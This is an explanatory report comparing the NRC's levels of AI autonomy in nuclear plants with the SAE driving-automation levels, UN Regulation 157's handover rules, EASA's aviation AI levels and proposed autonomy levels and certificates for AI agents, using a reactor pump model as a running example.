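The best-known scale of automation is for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued it in 2014 in a document called J3016. It has six levels, from 0 to 5. The NRC's table also runs from people doing the work to a machine working alone, but the same number rarely means the same thing on both scales. Regulators have attached detailed legal duties to systems at particular SAE levels, but the NRC has not done this for its own levels.

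The current edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 and replaces the April 2021 edition. SAE changed the short descriptions of the levels to make the differences easier to understand. For example, SAE Level 2 was called "partial driving automation" and is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE points out that these descriptions are not the definitions. The new edition still defines each level by the roles of the person, the automation and the rest of the vehicle, so the detailed definitions in the 2021 edition most likely still hold in substance.

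### How SAE defines its levels

The definitions depend on four concepts:

- The driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what happens, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Deciding where and when to travel is not part of it.
- Object and event detection and response is the part of the driving task that involves noticing things, such as a stalled car ahead, and reacting to them.
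- The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.
- The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

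At SAE Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at SAE Level 2 it controls both. At both levels it can recognise only some objects and events, so the driver must keep watching the road. At SAE Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to perform the fallback. At SAE Level 4 the system performs the fallback as well. SAE Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

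Suppose a radar sensor fails while a car is steering itself along a motorway. At SAE Level 2 the driver should already be watching and has to take over at once. At SAE Level 3 the driver may have been watching a film, so the system alerts them and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. At SAE Level 4 they may be asleep, because the system can pull over by itself.

The SAE levels cover only systems that drive on a "sustained" basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. The levels also exclude systems that only warn or inform the driver.

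### The two scales side by side

| Number | SAE Level | NRC Level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The plant uses no AI | At NRC Level 0, fixed-rule automation may do an entire job |
| 1 | The system controls steering or speed, and the driver does the rest | AI helps a person decide and could not affect safety, security or control | The SAE system acts on the vehicle |
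| 2 | The system controls steering and speed, and the driver supervises | AI recommends, and a person vets the advice, decides and acts | The SAE system acts, while the NRC system only advises |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in defined conditions, and a person takes over when necessary | AI decides and acts under human oversight | The person in the car does not have to supervise |
| 4 | The system does all the driving and the fallback in defined conditions | AI decides and acts without human oversight | The NRC does not require the AI to be able to reach a safe state |
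| 5 | The same as SAE Level 4, in all conditions in which people can drive | No such level | The NRC's scale does not take operating conditions into account |

Level 2 is the most misleading number that the two scales share. A car that steers itself while the driver watches is at SAE Level 2, but a trained model that ran the cooling pumps by itself while an operator watched would be at NRC Level 3. A reader who knew only the SAE levels might think that a system at NRC Level 2 operates equipment, when a person does.

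SAE Level 3 has no exact counterpart in the NRC's table. At that level, nobody has to watch the system, but somebody has to respond when it issues an alert. SAE calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring. The NRC's phrase "human oversight" could mean either. NRC Level 3 might cover both an operator who watches the pump display for a whole shift and one who does other work until an alarm sounds, although the second would need time to find out what was happening.

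SAE also distinguishes between giving a driving system remote advice and driving the car remotely when the system fails. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to*, treats Waymo's driverless taxis as SAE Level 4. A taxi can stay at that level even if it sometimes gets remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of an object, and a person looking through its cameras tells the system that the object is an empty bag. The system still does the driving. If the car relied on that person to drive it when the system failed, it would be at SAE Level 3.

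This distinction would be useful for supervising microreactors remotely. Staff at a distant control centre might tell the mine reactor's controller to ignore a faulty thermometer, or move the control rods themselves. The NRC's table does not show whether either kind of help, given only on request, is enough oversight for NRC Level 3.

### Automation with and without AI

SAE's levels do not depend on how developers build the software. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is SAE Level 1 whether it uses a fixed formula or a neural network. On the NRC's scale, replacing a fixed formula with a neural network can by itself move a system from Level 0 to Level 3 or 4.

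Emergency braking is at SAE Level 0 because it acts only briefly, and it would stay there even if it used a neural network. The reactor protection system is at NRC Level 0 because it contains no AI, so adding a neural network would move it out of that level.

SAE's approach is better for describing what people have to do, since a driver needs to know when to take over, not how the software works. A nuclear regulator needs to know both, so it would make sense to record the use of AI separately from how work is divided between people and software.

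SAE also avoids two words prominent in the NRC's table. It rejects "autonomous" partly because people use it for everything from driver assistance to full automation, and partly because some driving-automation systems depend on outside communication. It discourages "control" because the word has different meanings in law, engineering and everyday speech. The NRC uses "control" to separate NRC Level 1 from the higher levels but doesn't define it.

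### Operating conditions and consequences

The NRC's table of levels mixes autonomy with possible effects on safety. SAE's scale also mixes two separate variables: the division of work between a person and a system, and the conditions in which the system operates. SAE acknowledges this in the scale's 2021 edition. It combines the variables for simplicity and compensates by asking manufacturers to state the conditions along with the level, so a claim that a feature is at SAE Level 4 is incomplete without them.

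The conditions a system must handle can affect how hard it is to build and test more than its level of autonomy does. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at SAE Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks closed to other traffic. An SAE Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Similarly, in a nuclear plant, a trained controller that chooses between two pumps only at steady power might need no supervision and still be easier to test than a supervised one that must also handle start-ups and accidents.

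For this reason SAE does not rank its levels by merit or technical sophistication, whereas the NRC expects that higher levels may need more scrutiny. The airport shuttle shows that they do not always. A company could avoid the problem by describing its pump model as "NRC Level 3, at steady power, with both pumps available", which would give a reviewer much more information than the level alone.

The NRC's scale has one advantage over SAE's in that it accounts for safety. A system that parks a car at walking pace and one that drives at motorway speed can both be SAE Level 4, although a mistake by the second could kill several people. SAE leaves such differences in risk to regulators.

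### Legal duties under UN Regulation 157

Neither J3016 nor the NRC's 2023 plan imposes requirements, and SAE notes in the 2026 edition of J3016 that it is not a safety standard. Unlike the NRC's levels, SAE's levels describe systems for which other bodies have written binding rules.

The clearest example is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed without continuous supervision. The driver must take over on request, so these systems are at SAE Level 3. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) record lists 57 parties to it. The original version applied to motorways at up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

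The regulation sets rules for the driver, the handover and a failed handover. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. The system gives a warning unless at least two of these signs have each confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over.

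After a transition demand, the system keeps driving and makes its warnings more insistent within four seconds. According to an earlier UNECE text, any screen the driver was using for something else must stop showing it as soon as the demand begins. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and stops the car, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

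At 130 km/h a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the limit then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the end of the motorway section is known in advance, the system therefore has to alert the driver more than half a kilometre before it, so that the car can stop in time if nobody responds.

The regulation also specifies how well the system must drive. For example, the copy on Lexploria, a legal research website, has a formula for the smallest allowed distance to the car in front:

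minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the required gap of 1.6 seconds is about 27 metres. An inspector can measure that gap on a test track, but nobody can measure whether a system has enough "human oversight".

Under J3016, the driver is expected to perform the fallback at SAE Level 3. If the driver fails to respond, the system may stop the car but is not required to. UNECE made the stop compulsory. The Level 3 definition describes the handover to the driver, which is the weak point, but regulators had to decide for themselves how to address it.

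Rules for other levels impose different duties. The UN's rules on driver control assistance systems cite J3016 and treat these systems as SAE Level 2. EU rules exempt fully automated vehicles, which are at a higher level, from driver availability monitoring because there may be no driver to monitor.

China has gone further in setting requirements by level. A draft standard from June would require every automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, according to the Chinese business news report *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (贝壳财经, 2026). Systems equivalent to SAE Level 3 would have to follow a lane, change lanes and cross junctions other than roundabouts. Those equivalent to Level 4 could qualify without crossing junctions if they were also able to move into the next lane to get around an obstacle. The draft gave 1 July 2027 as its starting date. China Daily's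 *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported the release of the mandatory standard in August.

### Misunderstood levels and slow handovers

A common criticism of the SAE levels is that people treat an SAE Level 2 car as if it could drive itself. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. Of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The share was 33 percent or less for each of four other SAE Level 2 systems.

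This is good evidence that drivers misunderstand the systems, but weaker evidence against the levels. All five systems were at the same level, so the level cannot explain why people trusted one more than the others. The survey gave people the products' names, and "Autopilot" may suggest that the car needs no help.

The misunderstanding can be fatal. In 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had steered towards the barrier and that the driver did not respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. He was still the driver by SAE's definition, because the levels describe the role the design gives a person, not what the person does, which is a sensible way to classify a system but does not prevent crashes.

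SAE has responded mostly by changing its wording. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated-driving graphic* (2019) presented a new chart meant to make the levels clearer to consumers. In 2021 SAE named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", and in 2026 it added the need for supervision to their short descriptions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a review of the standard's first ten years, describes a similar shift from technical vocabulary towards the roles of people. These changes may help, but a driver who never reads the standard will learn more from the car's name, advertising and alarms.

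The other main criticism concerns SAE Level 3, where a person who has stopped paying attention may suddenly have to drive. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and found that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. There was no emergency, so some drivers may have taken their time. But a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding the traffic, so even a quick takeover may be unsafe.

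Under UN Regulation 157, the slowest of these drivers would not have taken over before the car began to stop. Because the regulation does not rely completely on the driver, it handles slow takeovers better than a clearer definition of SAE Level 3 would, though a car that stops in a motorway lane creates another danger.

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of SAE's J3016 committee accepted that the levels had been controversial from the start but defended them as a coherent convention. This defence is reasonable if the levels are only vocabulary, but less convincing when a level determines which rules apply, because manufacturers assign the levels themselves. SAE accepts that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, since it reflects what the manufacturer intended. A manufacturer could therefore have a reason to claim SAE Level 2 for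 an ambitious system and leave responsibility with the driver, much as a nuclear company might prefer to claim NRC Level 1.

Nextgov overstated the role of the NRC's levels in 2022 when it reported that the agency's regulatory measures would vary with a project's level. The draft plan said only that they "may" vary.

### What a specification for NRC Level 3 could contain

UN Regulation 157 suggests what the NRC would need to add to NRC Level 3 to make it useful to a company. The last column below is an illustration for the pump model, which switches cooling to a standby pump while an operator supervises:

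| Subject | UN Regulation 157 | Possible rule for the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between directions, at up to 130 km/h | Steady reactor power, two working pumps and vibration sensors that agree |
| Availability of a person | In the seat, belted and showing recent signs of alertness | A named operator on shift who is not handling another emergency |
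| Time to take over | Normally at least ten seconds | Long enough for a tested crew to diagnose the fault and act |
| If nobody responds | The car turns on its hazard lights and stops | A separate fixed-rule system keeps cooling water flowing |
| Records | Times of activation, transition demands and emergency actions | The same, with the sensor readings and the model's version |

The time to take over would have to come from an analysis of the plant. Suppose the equipment overheats 20 minutes after it loses cooling, and the fixed-rule system needs two minutes to start a pump. That system must act by minute 18. If the slowest crew in simulator tests needed eight minutes to find and fix the problem, the model must alert the crew by minute 10. If the model instead worked on the problem alone until minute 15, the crew would have only three minutes, even though an operator was nominally supervising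 the model throughout.

The rule on availability would be harder to write. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are closed, but an operator may be awake and still not understand what the model is doing. Regular handover exercises would probably show more than a camera. A company might also have to choose whether the crew supervises constantly or responds to an alarm, and then test the crew in that role.

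The list could also include cybersecurity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute's assessment of NRC guidance called for thorough cybersecurity testing of AI whether or not the AI is part of a safety system. For the pump model, this testing should cover the alarm that calls the operator, because an attacker who silenced it could prevent the handover without tampering with the pumps.

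One regulation could not cover every reactor system in as much detail as UN Regulation 157, which works partly because it concerns a single function that is much the same in every car. A pump, a turbine and a set of control rods need different rules. The NRC could still require each applicant to address the same list of subjects and justify its numbers.

### Where cars and reactors differ

A car at motorway speed may hit something within seconds, so any handover to the driver has to be quick. Reactor events vary much more in speed. Some need a faster response than any person could give, so plants leave them to automatic protection. Others develop over hours. Designers commonly make sure that operators don't have to act in the first 10 to 30 minutes after an accident begins. The extra time makes human oversight more realistic than in a car, provided that the crew knows about the problem from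 the start.

Drivers also differ from reactor operators. Most drivers pass one test and then drive alone for decades, while reactor operators train repeatedly in simulators and work in crews. But drivers usually get plenty of practice because they drive manually on other roads, and they can see an obstacle directly through the windscreen. An operator supervising a reliable model may go years without doing the model's job by hand and has to rely on instruments, which may be the same ones that gave the model bad data.

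The most important difference is in the safe state. For SAE, the minimal risk condition is a stopped vehicle. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this heat as a share of the earlier power:

share of power ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

t is the time in seconds since the shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds. After a year of operation, the share is about 6.4 percent one second after shutdown, 1.1 percent after an hour and 0.47 percent after a day. For a large plant that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.47 percent is about 14 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after an earthquake, but three of them melted when a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling.

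The pump model therefore cannot use stopping as its fallback. If it switches off both pumps when it cannot handle a situation, it may cause the accident the operator was supposed to prevent. Its fallback has to keep the plant cool for hours or days, which requires electricity, water and working equipment.

If a failure completely disables the automated driving system, the system cannot perform its own fallback. A separate vehicle function may then stop the car, but SAE does not count that function as part of the automated driving system. This is one SAE distinction that carries over well to reactors, where it matches the case for keeping the protection system independent of the controller.

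The comparison with cars works better for some microreactors. The 5-megawatt mine reactor might produce 15 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after shutdown, by the same formula, it would produce about 70 kilowatts. If air flowing around the reactor could, without pumps or people, remove that heat and the larger amount produced in the first hours, shutting down would be close to the car's safe stop. The controller would then only need to shut the reactor down or let the protection system do it.

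## Duties tied to autonomy levels in European aviation and proposals for AI agents

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's safety rules for civil aviation. Like the NRC, it sorts AI into levels by how much of the work people do. It has also set out what a company should demonstrate at most of those levels, which the NRC has not done. Three researchers have proposed certificates that would cap the autonomy of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

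### EASA's six levels

EASA set out its levels in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024. They build on the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined in 2000. The last column applies them to the pump-vibration model:

| EASA Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Pump model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | Warns that a bearing is wearing out |
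| 1B, human assistance | Helps a person choose what to do | Full | Recommends switching to the standby pump |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts, and may decide, under the user's direction | Full | Works the valves after the operator orders the switch |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions fairly independently | Partial | Switches pumps while the operator follows along |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and a person steps in after an alert | Limited | Runs the pumps and calls the operator if it cannot cope |
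| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Runs the pumps with nobody to call |

EASA Level 1B differs from Level 1A in that the AI supports a decision, for example by suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change. At EASA Level 2A, the AI can act by itself, for example by continuing an automatic landing, but the pilot can still abort the landing.

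EASA Level 2B adds some authority for the AI, a shared understanding of the situation and the ability to change how the work is divided in real time. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. At Level 3A, a person might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert. Level 3B differs from 3A only in that no person supervises.

These borders separate systems that the NRC's table groups together. The control-room alarm filter would be at EASA Level 1A and the procedure adviser at EASA Level 1B, although both are at NRC Level 2. The valve sequencer has no clear NRC Level but would be at EASA Level 2A, where EASA puts AI that carries out a user's decision. The concept paper is not quite consistent, since a note also allows some automatic action at EASA Level 1.

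A company unsure of a system's level should assume the higher one. This rule weakens the incentive to argue for a lower level, while the NRC's vague border between Levels 1 and 2 leaves that incentive in place.

A system is also rated at the highest level it can reach, even when it is operating at a lower one. If the pump model needs consent on quiet nights but switches pumps by itself in an emergency, its emergency behaviour determines its level. This rule settles how to rate adaptive automation, but it requires more evidence for a capability the plant may rarely use.

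EASA warns companies not to divide a system too finely when rating it. A filter that removes noise from the vibration signal runs without supervision, so rating it separately could put the pump model at EASA Level 3B even if an engineer makes every decision. The NRC would face the same problem if it rated an AI function by function. It could avoid this by rating only the tasks that people share with the AI, and not the AI's internal steps.

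### Human override at each level

The user's power to override the AI changes at almost every step of EASA's scale. At Level 1, the user can ignore advice they distrust. At Level 2A, the user must be able to check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the AI makes some decisions without waiting for a check. At Level 3A, the user can override only selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it, and at Level 3B nobody can override the AI.

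Suppose the pump model makes 40 adjustments in a shift. At EASA Level 2A, the operator must be able to check all 40, so a reviewer would ask whether the operator has time to do so. At EASA Level 2B, the operator might learn of some adjustments only as they happen, so the reviewer would ask whether the display makes them clear and whether the operator can reverse them. At EASA Level 3A, the operator might see only the one adjustment that sets off an alarm, so the reviewer would mainly ask whether the alarm still works when the model itself is at fault.

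All three designs could be at NRC Level 3, because each involves "human oversight". EASA's definitions give a reviewer more specific criteria to test against.

The power to override a system does not help a user who never notices the error. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough and that the role must be workable. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks companies to assess whether users will lose skills, to train them accordingly, and to ensure that a system carries "no risk of creating over-reliance". No company could demonstrate the absence of that risk, because people tend to over-rely on automation that is usually reliable.

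### Evidence by level and by criticality

The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on two factors, the AI level and criticality. Aviation already expresses criticality as an assurance level. For equipment on aircraft, these levels run from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to D, where its effect would be minor.

The concept paper lists objectives for a company to meet, such as documenting how people will use the system. Some apply from EASA Level 1A upwards, others start at 1B or 2A, and some apply only at 2B. Depending on the assurance level, the company should meet an applicable objective, may choose whether to meet it, or should meet it "with independence", meaning that someone other than the developer verifies the work.

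EASA describes the AI level and the assurance level as largely independent, and notes that even an application at its Level 1A could be safety-critical. The NRC's table ranks an adviser used during an accident below a model that runs a minor valve. EASA's scheme corrects this weakness. The adviser would have a low AI level and a high assurance level, and the valve model the reverse, so both would need substantial evidence, though for different reasons.

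EASA will also at first accept no AI components at assurance levels A or B if the AI learned from labelled examples, and only level D if it found patterns in unlabelled data. These limits apply regardless of the amount of human oversight. EASA cites a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives.

Much of the evidence concerns training, because nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to written rules. EASA's term for this is "learning assurance". A company has to show that its data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works on data it has not seen. For the last of these, EASA uses a standard idea from learning theory:

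error on new data ≤ error on training data + generalisation gap

The gap is an upper estimate of how much worse the model may do on new data. If a landing aid misjudges 0.1 percent of its training images and the gap is 0.4 percentage points, the safety analysis should assume an error rate of up to 0.5 percent, or one image in 200. EASA acknowledges that such figures are hard to connect with the probabilities in a safety analysis. An error rate of one in 200 would also be far too high for many uses unless something else catches the errors.

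EASA therefore expects a further layer of protection if a company cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. This could be a monitor that detects bad outputs and hands over to a traditional backup system. A company is more likely to need this layer at higher AI levels or higher criticality. Bye argues that reactor safety should rest on independent protection, which leads to much the same design. But EASA does not let a company use the backup to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

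The duties continue after approval. The company sets thresholds in advance, records how the system performs, and investigates when the results drift. The model must be frozen when EASA approves it.

### The 2025 rulemaking proposal

The concept paper is not binding, though EASA can refer to it when certifying a particular product. The agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 to turn the paper's ideas into rules. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance and human–AI teaming, which are EASA Levels 1 and 2.

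EASA told the training magazine Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal classifies AI by its level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. Models may not keep learning in service. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields.

The first consultation was due to close in February 2026, but the rules do not appear to be final as of December. In its September conference paper, EASA still called the NPA a proposal. That month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. The AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

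Guidance for EASA Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says in its announcement that the new issue covers operations in which the user is remote or absent.

An unsigned blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two further ideas in that draft. Under "delegated oversight", a separate system would do the human supervisor's job. Under "net safety benefit", an AI that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, within limits.

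The second idea is relevant to X-energy's question to the NRC about how to compare an imperfect person with an imperfect AI. It gives a company credit for errors the AI prevents as well as counting those it causes. The idea is somewhat circular, because a company needs good evidence of the benefit before it can provide less evidence for the AI. Results from trial operation alongside human crews could resolve this circularity.

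The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the direction of the rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA Level 2A leaves full authority with the user, so the main conflict begins at 2B, where the virtual co-pilot could replace a crew member. Pilots have jobs at stake, but their argument that the technology is immature resembles EASA's reason for the ceiling on criticality.

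The dispute may stay theoretical for some time. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez said in the same article that EASA does not expect to approve any system at its Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or at 3B before 2050. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first uses might be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection.

If Mitchell is right, EASA is writing rules for human–AI teaming about a decade before it expects to need them. Companies then know what to aim for, which is what the nuclear industry asked of the NRC. But the details of the rules may not suit the systems that companies eventually build.

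### User roles and autonomy certificates for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the role of the user, not the machine. An agent that buys spare bearings for a plant could work in any of the five ways:

- With the user as operator, the engineer directs every step and the agent acts on command.
- With the user as collaborator, the two plan and place the order together.
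- With the user as consultant, the agent runs the purchase but asks which supplier the engineer prefers.
- With the user as approver, it asks only in specified risky cases, such as orders above $10,000.
- With the user as observer, the engineer can only watch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from its capabilities and operating environment, so a developer could give a very capable agent little freedom.

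One proposed use for the levels is an autonomy certificate. The developer would submit a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the agent stays within a certain level. An independent body would assess the argument and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The certificate for the purchasing agent might allow the approver level for orders from known suppliers. If the developer later replaced the underlying model or gave the agent access to the plant's maintenance system, the evidence would describe an earlier version of the agent.

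The method for testing an agent's level is less settled. One of their early ideas is to measure how little user involvement an agent needs to complete a set of tasks. But this partly measures capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. For example, an agent may be designed to ask before placing an order even if it can place every order alone, or it may never ask even if it often gets orders wrong. For a certificate at the approver level, a better test would give the agent risky orders and count how often it stops for approval.

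The approver level also depends on the developer's list of risky cases. If the developer did not include an order for a counterfeit bearing at a normal price, the agent would not ask the engineer about it, and the engineer would have no reason to check.

### Later scales for agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) later adopted these levels in assessing the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels.

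Other scales differ on what a level should measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. In one, the lowest level covers a single automated task and the next covers a range of tasks, so the scale measures breadth as well as independence. Another, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, links higher autonomy to advances in general capability, whereas Feng and colleagues separate the two. Separating them is more useful for a regulator, because a company can limit what an agent may do alone however capable the model becomes.

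*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) separates autonomy from permission. For example, a plant might permit an agent to help order safety equipment but still require a person to approve each order. At the five levels, an agent only observes (A0), proposes actions (A1), acts after human approval (A2), acts alone within set limits (A3), or delegates authority to other agents (A4).

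This scale fills two gaps in the user-role scheme. The role of "approver" does not show what the agent may buy, and none of the five roles covers an agent that hands work to others. But A3 does not specify whether anyone is watching. The level definitions are also part of a first version of the scheme and are not presented as universal.

### What "collaboration" means in each scheme

The NRC uses "collaboration" for its Level 2, where the AI only advises. EASA would call that assistance and put it at its Level 1B. EASA uses "collaboration" for its Level 2B, where the AI makes some of the decisions and carries them out, which is closer to NRC Level 3. Feng and colleagues use "collaborator" for the user of an agent that also acts, while Morris and colleagues use it for the AI.

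The term "consultant" is just as confusing. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that helps only when a person asks, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an agent that takes the lead.

The nearest matches are as follows:

| NRC Level | EASA Level | User's role with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI not used | None, because EASA classifies only AI | None |
| 1, insight | 1A or 1B, if an error could not affect safety | No clear match |
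| 2, collaboration | 1A or 1B, if an error could affect safety | Operator, though the agent carries out the action |
| 3, operation | 2A, 2B or 3A | Collaborator, consultant or approver, or an observer who can intervene |
| 4, fully autonomous | 3B | None, because even an observer monitors the agent |

EASA now also has a Level 0, but unlike the NRC's, it covers systems that use AI. In its September paper, EASA uses the level for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision.

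### What the NRC could borrow

The NRC could most easily adopt EASA's classification rules, which would require no new research. Under these rules, a company would assume the higher level when in doubt, rate a system by its highest capability, and justify the result in writing.

EASA's two-way list of objectives would take more work to adopt but would be more useful. The NRC already ranks equipment by its importance to risk, and its staff have used that ranking to grade equipment monitoring. A second scale for human involvement would capture the change when an AI model for a pump moves from advising to acting. The NRC could also set a temporary ceiling, for example by stating that it will not yet accept trained models in reactor protection systems. Companies would then know which applications not to prepare.

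EASA also has an answer to the question Brian Golchert of Westinghouse asked the NRC about AI used to design equipment. In the September paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the company should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. By that rule, Westinghouse might not have to qualify its optimisation algorithm if independent tests fully verified the design.

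The NRC could adopt the agent certificates' practice of tying a level to one version of a system in one setting. A retrained model would then need a new assessment, even if its level stayed the same.

EASA's approach depends on conditions that don't apply to the NRC. EASA approves an aircraft design before airlines fly it, so the applicant has to present its evidence to EASA. Under section 50.59, a nuclear licensee can often install an AI tool without prior NRC approval, so a list of objectives would have little effect unless the licensee's engineers were required to use it. The AI Act also gives EASA a legal reason to write AI rules, whereas the NRC has chosen to rely mainly on its existing rules.

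Evidence about a system is also easier to reuse in aviation, because hundreds of aircraft of one type can carry the same system. Large US reactors differ from one another, so a model trained on one plant's pumps may not work at another. Factory-built microreactors would be more like aircraft in this respect.

The user roles for agents would need the most change. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent's actions could be approved with no person involved. In a reactor, that arrangement would belong at NRC Level 4. An independent certifier could not take over the licensee's responsibility for safety. A certificate based on office tasks would also be weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a plant, where its mistakes may be impossible to undo.
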